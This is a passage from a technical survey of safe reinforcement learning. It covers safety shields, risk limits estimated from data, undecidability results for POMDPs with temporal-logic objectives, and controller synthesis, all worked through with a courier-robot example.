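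A shield removes or replaces actions that could violate a safety specification. It works from the first training step, but the designer has to know more about the environment.

| Method | Guarantee during training | Guarantee after training | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | none | none in general, since the best policy may break the rule | size of the penalty |
| Limit on expected cost | none | average cost within the limit, if training has converged | the limit d |
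| Shield with zero tolerance | no violations, if the model is right | no violations, if the model is right and the shield stays on | a model of what the environment can do |

### How to build a shield

Take a wet day and a hall with three cells in a row, where cell 3 is next to the corridor. The hall floor is smooth, so when the courier brakes, it either stops at once or slides one cell further. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues has five steps:

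1. The designer writes the safety specification as an automaton with safe states and an error state. For G ¬*wet*, one safe state is enough, and *wet* leads to the error state.
2. The designer writes an abstraction of the environment, a second automaton that describes what can happen after each action. It must allow everything that the real environment can do, and it may allow more. It needs no probabilities, and it can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the parcel. The courier's abstraction records its cell and whether it is moving.
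3. An algorithm combines the two automata into a safety game. In each round, the environment picks an observation and the agent picks an action. The agent wins if the specification automaton never reaches the error state.
4. The algorithm computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever. It starts with all safe states and removes any state in which every action could lead outside the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
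5. In each state, the shield permits the actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region, whatever the environment does.

For the courier, this gives:

| State | "Drive" leads to | "Brake" leads to | In the winning region? | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, stopped | cell 2, moving | cell 1, stopped | yes | both |
| Cell 2, stopped | cell 3, moving | cell 2, stopped | yes | brake |
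| Cell 2, moving | cell 3, moving | cell 2 or 3, stopped | yes | brake |
| Cell 3, stopped | corridor | cell 3, stopped | yes | brake |
| Cell 3, moving | corridor | cell 3, stopped, or corridor | no | – |

A courier that is moving in cell 3 may slide into the corridor even if it brakes, so the algorithm removes that state. The shield therefore stops the courier from driving on when it is in cell 2, although cell 3 is dry. A check that only looked for water in the next cell would intervene too late.

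Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The game for this small problem has 602 states.

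Within the model, a shield never blocks every action, because every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the agent in that region. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, taking that action would leave a nonzero probability of a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards.

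Both results depend on the abstraction. If the courier can slide two cells, the shield still permits braking in cell 2, which may take the courier into the corridor. The game also counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, so once the environment does something the designer left out, the shield permits every action. A more cautious abstraction would allow slides of up to two cells, but then the shield would never let the courier drive out of cell 1 towards the corridor. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but consider it unavoidable wherever the set of safe actions depends on the state.

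### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses one. Learning with such a shield amounts to learning in an MDP without the unsafe actions. Algorithms that converge in ordinary MDPs therefore still converge, provided the agent also sees the shield's state where this matters. The learning algorithm must handle a list of actions that changes from step to step.

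A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. It works with any learning algorithm and with policies that are already trained. During training, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from a correction. Suppose the courier chooses "drive" in cell 2 and the shield brakes instead. The designer can punish "drive" or give it the reward that braking earned. If "drive" gets that reward, the agent has no reason to stop choosing it. Even punishment does not guarantee that the final policy avoids "drive", so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

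Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. They built the grid-world, car and tank shields in two seconds or less. The shielded agents kept to their safety rules and usually learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. These were small problems with simple rules, but the results showed that enforcing safety during training need not slow learning.

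### Allowing a small risk

A shield with zero tolerance blocks any action that could lead to a violation with positive probability, however tiny. In a noisy environment, this can rule out almost everything. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if its risk is below a threshold δ. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk as

risk(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · m(s′),

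where m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′. If no action is below the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones. The agent always has something to do, but in such states the threshold no longer holds.

The risk over a whole run can exceed the threshold even when every action meets it. Suppose a patrolling courier can either pass the mouth of the wet corridor, with a 1% chance of skidding in, or take a safe detour. With δ = 1%, the shield permits the pass because the courier could take the detour every time afterwards. But the shield repeats this calculation at each pass without counting the risk already taken. After 100 passes, the probability of at least one skid is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

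*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that limit the risk of the whole run. It proves that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy alone. In a version of the paper's example, the courier starts at the north door or the south door with equal probability. From either door, it can take a dry detour or a short cut through the wet corridor, and the designer accepts a 50% chance that it gets wet. A policy that takes the short cut from only one of the doors is within the limit, but under a policy that takes it from both, the courier always gets wet. A shield that leaves both one-door policies alone must allow the short cut from each door, so it also allows the policy that exceeds the limit.

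In any one run, the shield observes what the courier does at one door, but not what it would have done at the other. It must therefore block the short cut from at least one door, and this interferes with the safe policy that takes the short cut only from that door. The conflict disappears when the limit is 0, because then the short cut is unacceptable from either door.

Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. In one of their examples, an agent can take or avoid a 10% risk at each of two steps and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. Taking every risk gives a total of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. Suppose the limit is 20% and the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first risk. An "optimistic" shield assumes the agent will then avoid the second risk, calculates a total of 14.5% and permits the coin toss. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the agent will take the second risk, calculates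 23% and blocks the coin toss. Optimistic shields permit every safe policy but do not enforce the limit, while pessimistic shields enforce it but, in the experiments, permitted no more than a shield with zero tolerance.

A "saturated" shield enforces the limit and cannot permit any further policy without breaking it. For the two doors, one such shield always permits the short cut from the north and never from the south. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists and give an algorithm that gradually approaches one. The algorithm starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a record of an agent's choices. It adds a choice to the permitted set if even the riskiest policy that the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The order matters because choices added early may leave too little of the allowed risk for later ones. The algorithm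 can work from an existing log (offline) or during learning (online), but online it must wait until the end of each episode to update the shield, because updating mid-episode could permit unsafe policies.

The table gives results for an agent that ignores safety. Each cell shows the probability of a violation, followed by the share of actions that the shield permitted:

| Task and limit | Zero tolerance | Threshold per action | Online | Offline |
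|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 20% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management, 5% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |

In the slippery corridor, zero tolerance leaves the agent almost no choice of actions. The per-action threshold fails to keep the agent within the limit in the other two tasks, and it has no effect in power management. The new shields stay within the limit and usually permit more actions than zero tolerance, although the gain is sometimes negligible. In the drone task with a 1% limit, the offline and zero-tolerance shields both permitted 72% of actions for an agent that moved at random. Most offline shields needed about 40,000 construction steps to come close to their final permissiveness. The method also requires the exact transition probabilities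 of the environment.

### Shields from estimated probabilities

Designers rarely know these probabilities. Three methods from 2026 estimate them from data, but they differ in where the data comes from and how much safety they can guarantee.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume a simulator that can try any action in any state as often as necessary. For every transition, they compute an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. If the courier has passed the corridor 100 times in simulation without skidding, the 95% interval for the probability of a skid still runs from 0 to 3.6%. After 10,000 passes without a skid, the upper end is 0.04%. The intervals must be wider when there are many transitions, because every interval has to contain its true probability at once. The shield is "robust" because it uses the worst values within the intervals.

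Samples alone cannot rule out a rare event, as with the buttons in the two warehouses. The designer also has to know either which transitions can occur or a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability.

The robust shield also limits the risk of the whole run, using a budget. The budget starts at the accepted probability of a violation, such as 50% for the two doors. At every step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a new budget to each state that may follow. The shield requires the expected value of the new budgets, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, to be no higher than the current budget. It also rejects any budget too small for the agent to stay within from that state.

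Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows these rules respects the limit. They also prove that, under some further conditions, for every safe policy there is a permitted one with nearly the same return. This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues because here the agent declares its plans in advance. Before it knows its door, the courier can assign a budget of 100% to the north and 0% to the south, which averages 50%. The shield can then permit the northern short cut and block the southern one. A courier with the opposite plan can swap the budgets.

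In tests on media streaming, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pacman, these shields, built with an overall confidence of 95%, met the required safety level at every sample size for which they could be built. With few samples, the agents earned less reward than agents whose shields used the true probabilities, but the gap narrowed as the number of samples increased. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could satisfy the limit. Agents whose shields used the most likely probabilities, without intervals, often earned more reward but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Each safety estimate came from only 15 test episodes, so the proof supports the guarantee better than the experiments do.

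Brorholt and colleagues do not use such a simulator. Their agent learns in the environment itself, always starting from the initial state, and the designer must know which transitions are possible. Their "adaptive" method counts transitions as the agent learns and by default rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. A cautious shield could stop the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. The agent therefore tries a random action in 5% of steps, even if the shield would block it, so the design allows violations during training.

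The finished policies do not reliably stay within the limit either. The shield allows each action a 5% risk over the next 100 steps and does not count past risk. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs. The agent was often in states where no action seemed safe enough, so the shield allowed the least risky ones. At the crossroads, the adaptive shield eliminated violations but lowered the reward from 9.57 to 5.12. Eliminating violations required a lookahead of 100 steps, the length of the road. With a lookahead of 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of runs were unsafe, the same as without a shield.

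In another task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in:

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive shield | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

Here the shield prevents nearly all crashes, but with estimated probabilities the agent earns less than half the reward that a shield using the true probabilities would allow.

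Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that cannot experiment and must learn from a fixed dataset. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible, which states are unsafe and which states the agent should reach. From the data they build intervals that all contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence. The shield then permits an action if, even under the worst probabilities in these intervals, the agent can still reach its target safely with a high enough probability. This guarantee applies from the current state onwards, so risks can again add up over a run. It also assumes that every state has a sufficiently safe action. Where none exists, the shield permits the least risky ones.

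Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to algorithms that improve on an existing policy and stay close to it where data is scarce. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. With small datasets, the shielded versions earned more reward on average, and the improvement was usually larger in the worst 1% of runs. In Pacman, even the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. On a frozen lake with holes, however, shielded agents with little data learned to avoid the holes but never reached the goal. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally well in most cases.

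### The work of writing a model

Data can supply the probabilities, but a designer still has to describe the states, the possible transitions and what counts as unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer argue that this work and a lack of convenient software have kept shields out of ordinary RL projects. Designers had to write the model in a specialised language and then connect the shield to the learning program by hand.

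Their Python library, tempestpy, automates most of the second task. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then applies the shield through Gymnasium, a widely used interface for RL environments. For grid worlds, their MiniGridSafe package also generates the model. The model can include slippery floors and other moving agents, which the shield can treat as opponents that always make the worst possible move.

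In one test, an agent had to cross slippery ground next to lava. Unshielded agents earned a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% slid in only a few times. In another test, an agent had to avoid a patrolling adversary. With a threshold of zero, it soon learned to reach the goal, but without a shield it never learned to avoid capture reliably.

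Outside these grid worlds, the user still has to write the model, along with a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. No such function exists if the courier can't see whether the floor is wet. The software also lists every state individually, so it only works for small state spaces.

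## What hidden states make impossible to compute

From here on, the courier cannot see the floor. It knows its position and has the sensor that is right 90% of the time. Many questions that can be answered quickly for an MDP now take exponential time, and others cannot be answered by any algorithm.

### The product POMDP and its policies

The product still consists of pairs ⟨s, q⟩ of an environment state and an automaton state, and the pairs change as they do in an MDP. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, build the product from a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), whose jumps are again extra actions for the agent. The product is a POMDP because the agent sees only an observation, which depends on the environment and not on q. The agent may therefore not know how far the task has progressed. A courier that enters the corridor with the parcel after one "dry" reading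 is in ⟨dry corridor, parcel held⟩ with probability 97.3% and in ⟨wet corridor, failed⟩ with probability 2.7%.

In a product MDP, the agent can choose its action based on the current pair. Here it cannot see the pair, and its latest observation is a poor substitute, so a policy has to map the whole history of actions and observations to an action. For discounted rewards, the belief can replace the history, as in any POMDP. For some endless tasks, the belief alone is not enough, as an example below shows.

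A real robot has limited memory. A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed set of nodes, which Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, define by four items:

- M is a finite set of nodes, and m₀ is the one in which the controller starts.
- σₙ(m) gives the probability of each action in node m.
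- σᵤ(m, o, a) gives the probability of each next node after action a and observation o.

Suppose a controller has three nodes. In the first, it reads the sensor and moves to the second if the reading is "dry". There it reads again, and another "dry" reading takes it to the third, where it crosses. Any "wet" reading returns it to the first node. Because the controller keeps no record of "wet" readings, it repeats the test until it gets two "dry" readings in a row, which eventually happens even on a wet day. It therefore enters the wet corridor in 20% of runs, as often as a courier without a sensor. If a "wet" reading instead leads to a fourth node that takes the long route, the figure drops to 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2%.

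### Which questions have an algorithm

A question is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer for every input after finitely many steps. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol collected the known results for POMDPs and added those for finite memory. They consider three kinds of objective:

- A Büchi objective requires the agent to visit certain states infinitely often, as in G F *depot*.
- A coBüchi objective requires it to leave certain states behind for good, as in F G *depot*.
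- A parity objective gives each state a whole number and requires the smallest number that recurs infinitely often to be even. Every LTL formula translates into a parity objective.

For each objective, one can ask whether some policy succeeds with probability one (almost surely), with probability above zero (positively), or with at least a given probability (quantitatively).

| Objective | Almost sure, unlimited memory | Almost sure, finite memory | Positive, unlimited memory | Positive, finite memory | Quantitative, either |
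|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | exponential | exponential | undecidable | exponential | undecidable |
| coBüchi | undecidable | exponential | exponential | exponential | undecidable |
| Parity | undecidable | exponential | undecidable | exponential | undecidable |

"Exponential" means that a question can be answered in exponential time but not in polynomial time. In an MDP, all of these questions can be answered in polynomial time.

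The negative results in the last column hold even when the objective is only to reach a target once. The proofs use environments without informative observations, where a policy amounts to a fixed sequence of actions. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes a proof that turns any computer program into such a POMDP, where a good enough policy exists exactly if the program halts. Limiting the agent to finite memory does not make the problem decidable, because a finite-state controller can store any finite sequence. Even with a guarantee that either some sequence succeeds with probability at least 99% or every sequence succeeds with probability at most 1%, no algorithm can always determine which is the case.

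The question can be undecidable even when the environment is small or fixed. Günter Rote proved that it is undecidable for one fixed machine of this kind when only the starting distribution changes. In a variant where each state has a numerical output, six states are enough to make the question undecidable.

The difficulty remains when a reward replaces the specification. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can always decide whether some infinite-horizon policy exceeds a given value. This holds for discounted total reward, undiscounted total reward and average reward per step. With discounting, a planner can still approximate the best value by ignoring everything beyond a distant enough horizon. For average rewards, even approximating the best value is impossible in general.

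### Why unlimited memory makes the difference

The other undecidable entries all concern policies with unlimited memory. Baier, Bertrand and Größer proved the basic cases in 2008. As an example of such a policy, suppose the floor is wet with probability 20% each day, independently of other days. The courier must use the corridor on infinitely many days and never enter it when the floor is wet. On day n, the courier reads the sensor until either "dry" or "wet" leads by n readings, then crosses if "dry" leads and takes the long route if "wet" leads.

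On a wet day, "dry" wins this race with probability 1 / (9ⁿ + 1). The chance of a wet crossing is therefore 2% on the first day, 0.24% on the second and 0.03% on the third. Over all days, these chances add up to less than 2.3%, so the courier succeeds forever with probability above 97.7%.

Every finite-state controller succeeds with probability zero. It can distinguish only finitely many sequences of readings, so if it keeps using the corridor, its daily risk can't fall below some fixed positive level, and it eventually gets wet. A policy that depends only on the belief also fails, because the belief is the same every morning and does not record how many days have passed.

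*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which round n fails with probability 1/2ⁿ, and builds an undecidability proof on it. The proof replaces the waiting with an arbitrary sequence of blind actions. The agent can then win almost surely if and only if there are sequences whose probability of success is arbitrarily close to 1, and no algorithm can decide whether such sequences exist.

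Restricting controllers to finite memory limits the search. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol proved that if any finite-state controller satisfies a parity objective almost surely or with positive probability, then so does one with at most 2^(3d|S|) nodes, where d is the number of priorities and |S| the number of states. For ten states and two priorities, that is about 10¹⁸ nodes. They argue that finite memory is what matters in practice because nobody can build a controller with infinite memory. The daily courier supports this view because, although all its finite controllers eventually fail, a robot that will work for ten years needs only enough nodes to last that long.

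The number of nodes can still be enormous. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) describes an agent that lands in one of several loops without seeing which. The loops' lengths are different prime numbers. Action i is fatal at the end of loop i, and a special action is fatal everywhere except at the end of a loop. By counting steps, the agent can find a safe ordinary action unless the step number is a multiple of every prime, in which case only the special action is safe. The agent may return to the start at each step, so long stays in a loop are rare, but they do occur. With the first ten primes, the loops have 129 states in total, and a safe controller needs at least 6,469,693,230 nodes.

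The same paper explains why positive satisfaction of a coBüchi objective is easier. If a policy has a positive probability of success, it also has a positive probability of reaching a state from which the agent could avoid the bad states with certainty. The algorithm looks for such a state, and the agent acts as if it were in that state. The agent may fail if that assumption is wrong, but positive satisfaction only requires a positive probability of success.

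Occasionally revealing the full state removes the undecidability. In a "strongly revealing" POMDP, every transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. Suppose each sensor reading has a 1% chance of coming with a perfect inspection of the floor. The courier can then wait for an inspection every day and cross only if the floor is dry, which takes a small controller and succeeds with probability one. Belly and colleagues proved that almost-sure satisfaction of any parity objective in such POMDPs can be decided in exponential time. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues proved in *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) that the best probability of satisfying the objective can also be approximated in exponential time.

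A designer can partially test other POMDPs by adding imaginary revealing signals and running the algorithm. If no policy succeeds almost surely with the extra information, none does without it. If a policy does succeed almost surely with the extra information, the test is inconclusive.

### What the belief support can settle

Most of the methods that come later rely on the decidable almost-sure cases, and these use the belief support. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability one from a belief b. Its probability of success is an average over the possible states, weighted by b:

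Pr(success from b) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr(success from s).

The average can be 1 only if every state with nonzero weight has a success probability of 1. Changing the weights then makes no difference, so the same policy succeeds from every belief with the same support.

This argument works for any objective. For reach-avoid and Büchi objectives, the agent needs to remember only the support, although it may have to choose among actions at random. An algorithm can therefore replace the infinitely many beliefs with a finite belief-support MDP, in which each state is a set of states the agent might be in. An action leads from one set to another if some observation could produce that change.

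Suppose the courier is in the hall with the parcel and must reach the depot without entering the wet corridor. The table gives the result of each action for each set of possible floor conditions:

| Support in the hall | Read the sensor | Enter the corridor | Take the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| {dry} | {dry} | depot | depot |
| {wet} | {wet} | violation | depot |
| {dry, wet} | {dry, wet} | depot or violation | depot |

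All three supports are winning because the long route always works. If that route is closed, only {dry} is winning. Reading the 90% reliable sensor never narrows {dry, wet}, so a courier that starts with that support is never allowed to enter the corridor. With a sensor that never misses water, a "dry" reading would narrow the support to {dry}, and the courier could cross.

An analysis that ignores probabilities can be too strict. Suppose one of two doors leads to the depot and the other to a pit, with equal chance, and a 90% reliable sensor indicates which is which. Once six more readings favor one door than the other, the courier can choose correctly with probability 99.9998%. More readings can bring that probability arbitrarily close to one, but the support always contains both possibilities, so no policy reaches the depot almost surely. Asadi and colleagues list the problem of deciding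 whether policies can come arbitrarily close to probability one as undecidable in general, even for reaching a target.

A POMDP with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports. If a warehouse has five corridors, each wet or dry, there are 32 floor conditions and about 4.3 billion possible supports. If each corridor has a sensor that never misses water, the courier can encounter only 32 of these, one for each combination of corridors known to be dry. In general, though, the growth is a serious obstacle. Junges and colleagues tried a compressed representation of the belief-support MDP but found that it usually didn't overcome the problem.

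Büchi objectives need an additional check because, if the support is always {depot, elsewhere}, the courier may be at the depot infinitely often or never. Zhou and colleagues therefore examine pairs of a true state and a support. The policy chooses actions using only the support, but it must reach accepting states infinitely often from every possible true state.

For coBüchi objectives, remembering only the support may not be enough, even when a small controller succeeds. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol give an example with six indistinguishable states, two of which the agent must eventually stop visiting. After the first step, all six states are always possible, so a policy based on the support must choose between actions a and b with the same probabilities at every step. Whether it always chooses a, always chooses b or mixes them at random, the agent keeps returning to the bad states forever.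 A two-node controller that alternates between a and b succeeds, because after finitely many visits to the bad states the agent settles into a loop between two good ones.

### Winning states that cannot share a policy

If a support is winning, so is every nonempty subset of it, because the same policy still wins when fewer states are possible. But the union of two winning supports may not be winning. Junges and colleagues prove that the union is winning if one policy wins from both supports.

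Zhou and colleagues give an example without a common policy. Their agent must visit s₂ or s₃ infinitely often. It has to choose action c in s₀ and action a in s₃, where c leads to a dead end. If the agent sees the state, it can alternate between s₀ and s₃ forever and succeed with probability one. But the two states look the same, and when the agent considers both possible, no action is right in both, so it cannot succeed with certainty. The states s₂ and s₅ also look the same, but the agent can always choose a in either, so it succeeds without knowing which one it is in.

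A planner that evaluates each state as if it were visible misses this difference. In the example, it rates a and c as equally good first moves, although only c is optimal. The error can be large. Suppose a belief assigns 60% probability to one state and 40% to another, the two states need different actions, and the wrong action is fatal. The planner adds the two probabilities and predicts certain success, but no policy can succeed with probability above 60%. The synthesis algorithm of Zhou and colleagues avoids this error by counting only states that share a winning policy.

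### When the agent has to guess for the automaton

The LDBA causes a related problem, because the agent makes the automaton's guesses in the product and may lack the information to make them well when states are hidden. Suppose that either a holds at every step or b does, with equal chance, and that the agent cannot influence this and always receives the same observation. The specification is F G a ∨ F G b, meaning that eventually a holds forever or b does. One LDBA for it has two jumps, one to the state "a from now on" and one to "b from now on". After a jump, the automaton moves to the state "broken" at the first step where the chosen proposition does not hold.

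1. In the first world the trace is {a}, {a}, {a}, …, which satisfies F G a. In the second it is {b}, {b}, {b}, …, which satisfies F G b. The formula therefore holds with probability 1, whatever the agent does.
2. Let x be the probability that the agent ever jumps to "a from now on", and y the probability that it ever jumps to "b from now on". It can jump only once, so x + y ≤ 1.
3. The observations carry no information about the world, so x and y are the same in both.
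4. The automaton accepts in the first world only after the first jump, and in the second world only after the second.
5. The probability of acceptance is therefore ½x + ½y, which is at most ½.

An agent that could observe the state would make the right jump. Kazemi and colleagues call a Büchi automaton "good for MDPs" if requiring the agent to make the automaton's guesses never lowers the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula in any MDP. That definition does not cover POMDPs. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless treat the best probability in the LDBA product as equal to the best probability of satisfying the formula, although in this example the first is ½ and the second is 1. The lower bounds their method certifies are still valid, because every trace the automaton accepts satisfies the formula.

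A deterministic automaton avoids the loss because it never has to guess. For this formula, a Rabin automaton with one state and two pairs of transition sets is enough. The first pair requires finitely many steps without a and infinitely many with a, and the second requires the same for b. Each world satisfies one of the pairs, so the automaton accepts with probability 1.

A better LDBA would also solve this example. It could have a single jump to a state that reads the next set of propositions and then requires whichever of a and b it found there. But no program that translates formulas into LDBAs can avoid the loss in every POMDP. Such a program would turn the almost-sure question for F G *depot*, a coBüchi objective, into one about a Büchi objective, which an algorithm can answer. That would contradict the undecidability of the coBüchi question.

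The designer of a persistence task therefore has to choose between a deterministic parity automaton and an LDBA. With the parity automaton, the product gives the true probability of success, but no algorithm can always decide whether that probability can be 1. With the LDBA, the algorithm always finishes and a "yes" is reliable, but a "no" may only mean that the agent could not tell when or where to jump. The courier's patrol, G F *depot* ∧ G ¬*wet*, does not require this choice because its Büchi automaton is already deterministic.

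## Planning with a known model

No algorithm can find the best policy for every temporal goal in a POMDP, so planners have to compromise, for instance by limiting the agent's memory, allowing only some kinds of formula, or accepting a lower bound on the probability of success. Planners also need the transition and observation probabilities, or a simulator that reproduces them.

A harder version of the courier's task shows the differences. The courier is in the hall with the parcel and has time for one sensor reading and one attempt to reach the depot. The corridor is wet with probability 0.2. The long route is blocked with probability 0.3, independently of the floor, and the courier can't see from the hall whether it is blocked. Crossing at once succeeds with probability 0.8, and taking the long route with probability 0.7. The best plan is to read the sensor, cross after "dry" and take the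 long route after "wet". It succeeds with probability 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.7 = 0.902, where 0.72 is the probability of a dry floor and a correct reading, and 0.26 is the probability of a "wet" reading.

### Controllers with a fixed amount of memory

If the designer fixes the number of nodes in a finite-state controller, the only unknowns are the probabilities of its actions and node changes. Once these are set, the POMDP and controller together form a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make. A model checker can compute in polynomial time the probability that this chain satisfies an LTL formula, so the difficulty lies in finding a good controller.

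Rangoli Sharan and Joel Burdick treated this as a numerical optimisation problem in 2014, as did Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick (2020), in *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications*. Such methods generally find only a local optimum, a controller that no small change improves. Suppose the courier has two nodes and always reads the sensor first. In node 1 it crosses. After a "wet" reading it moves to node 2 with probability x, where it takes the long route with probability y and otherwise stays in the hall. Its probability of success is

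0.8 − 0.08x + 0.182xy.

The second term is the loss from no longer crossing after a false alarm, and the third is the gain from using the long route. At x = y = 0, the courier succeeds with probability 0.8. Raising x alone lowers this probability because node 2 does nothing useful yet, and raising y alone has no effect because the courier never enters node 2. As long as y is below 0.44, no value of x helps. An optimiser that starts at x = y = 0 and makes small improvements therefore stops at 0.8, although x = y = 1 gives 0.902.

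The designer must also choose the number of nodes, and no algorithm can always determine how many a task needs. A controller with too few nodes may have no chance of success, while every extra node makes the optimisation larger.

### Controllers extracted from neural networks

A recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from step to step, can suggest a controller instead. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, use one in a loop:

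1. They compute a policy for an agent that sees the full state, and simulate it. They keep only the observations and actions from these runs and train the network to predict the actions.
2. They decide by hand how the controller changes nodes, for example whenever an observation repeats. The network supplies the action probabilities for each node and observation.
3. A model checker computes the probability that this controller satisfies the formula.
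4. If the probability is too low, the model checker's results identify the critical states, from which failure is too likely. A small optimisation problem adjusts the actions that lead there. New runs from these states provide more training data, and the loop starts again.

The guarantee covers the extracted controller but not the network, which may act differently. The loop may also end without a good enough controller.

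In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. On a grid of size 4, the method reached a success probability of 0.82 without memory, 0.91 with two memory nodes and 0.92 with four or eight. An existing tool, PRISM-POMDP, reached 0.93 but took 17 minutes, while the method's slowest run on this grid took 85 seconds. On a grid of size 5, PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory. The method reached 0.95 on a grid of size 30, which has about 4 million states, after seven hours. More memory nodes did not always help, as the success probability on a grid of size 10 was 0.85 with four nodes and 0.81 with eight.

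The training data has a more basic weakness. It comes from an agent that sees the state and so never needs to gather information. In a task where a robot can check whether rocks are valuable before collecting them, the training runs never included a check, and the method did worse than a conventional solver. A courier trained this way would never see an example of stopping to read the floor sensor.

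In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) extract the memory from the network as well. They insert a bottleneck that reduces the network's internal memory to a limited set of discrete values, which become the controller's nodes. If the controller fails the check, they change the amount of memory or retrain the network on the situations that caused the failure.

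### Planning with values for beliefs

Belief-based planners do not fix the memory in advance. They use the fact that the value of a fixed plan is a weighted average of its values in the possible states, with the belief as the weights. For the courier:

| Plan | Success if dry | Success if wet | Success at 20% wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Take the long route | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
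| Read, then cross after "dry" and take the long route after "wet" | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.902 |

Each plan has a vector of values, such as (0.97, 0.63), with one value for each state. A plan's value at a belief is the average of these values weighted by the belief's probabilities, and the best value at that belief is the largest such average over all plans. The number of possible plans grows rapidly with their length, so point-based value iteration keeps only the vectors that are best at a sample of beliefs. For discounted rewards, it can approximate the best value well.

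Planning for a temporal goal first requires a suitable reward. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies point-based planning to LTL without assuming that the agent can observe which propositions are true. The method takes the product of the POMDP and the formula's automaton, and finds the sets of states in which an agent that could fully observe the state could stay forever and satisfy the formula. It then gives a reward for reaching one of these sets.

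With this reward, the planner may report a higher probability of success than any policy achieves, because winning states that look the same to the agent may not share a winning policy.

### Finite tasks as a constraint on reward

The problem does not arise for LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL, because the probability of satisfying the formula equals the expected reward when a run earns 1 for ending in an accepting state of the automaton and 0 otherwise.

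Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, use this to combine a formula with an ordinary reward. Their agent should earn as much as possible while satisfying the formula with probability at least 1 − δ. As in the Lagrangian method for MDPs, a multiplier λ sets the weight of the constraint. Each round has three steps:

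1. A standard POMDP solver finds a policy that maximises expected reward plus λ times the probability of satisfaction.
2. Simulation estimates that policy's probability of satisfaction, p.
3. With g = p − (1 − δ), the algorithm replaces λ by Bλe^(−ηg) / (B + λ(e^(−ηg) − 1)), where η is a step size and B is an upper limit on λ.

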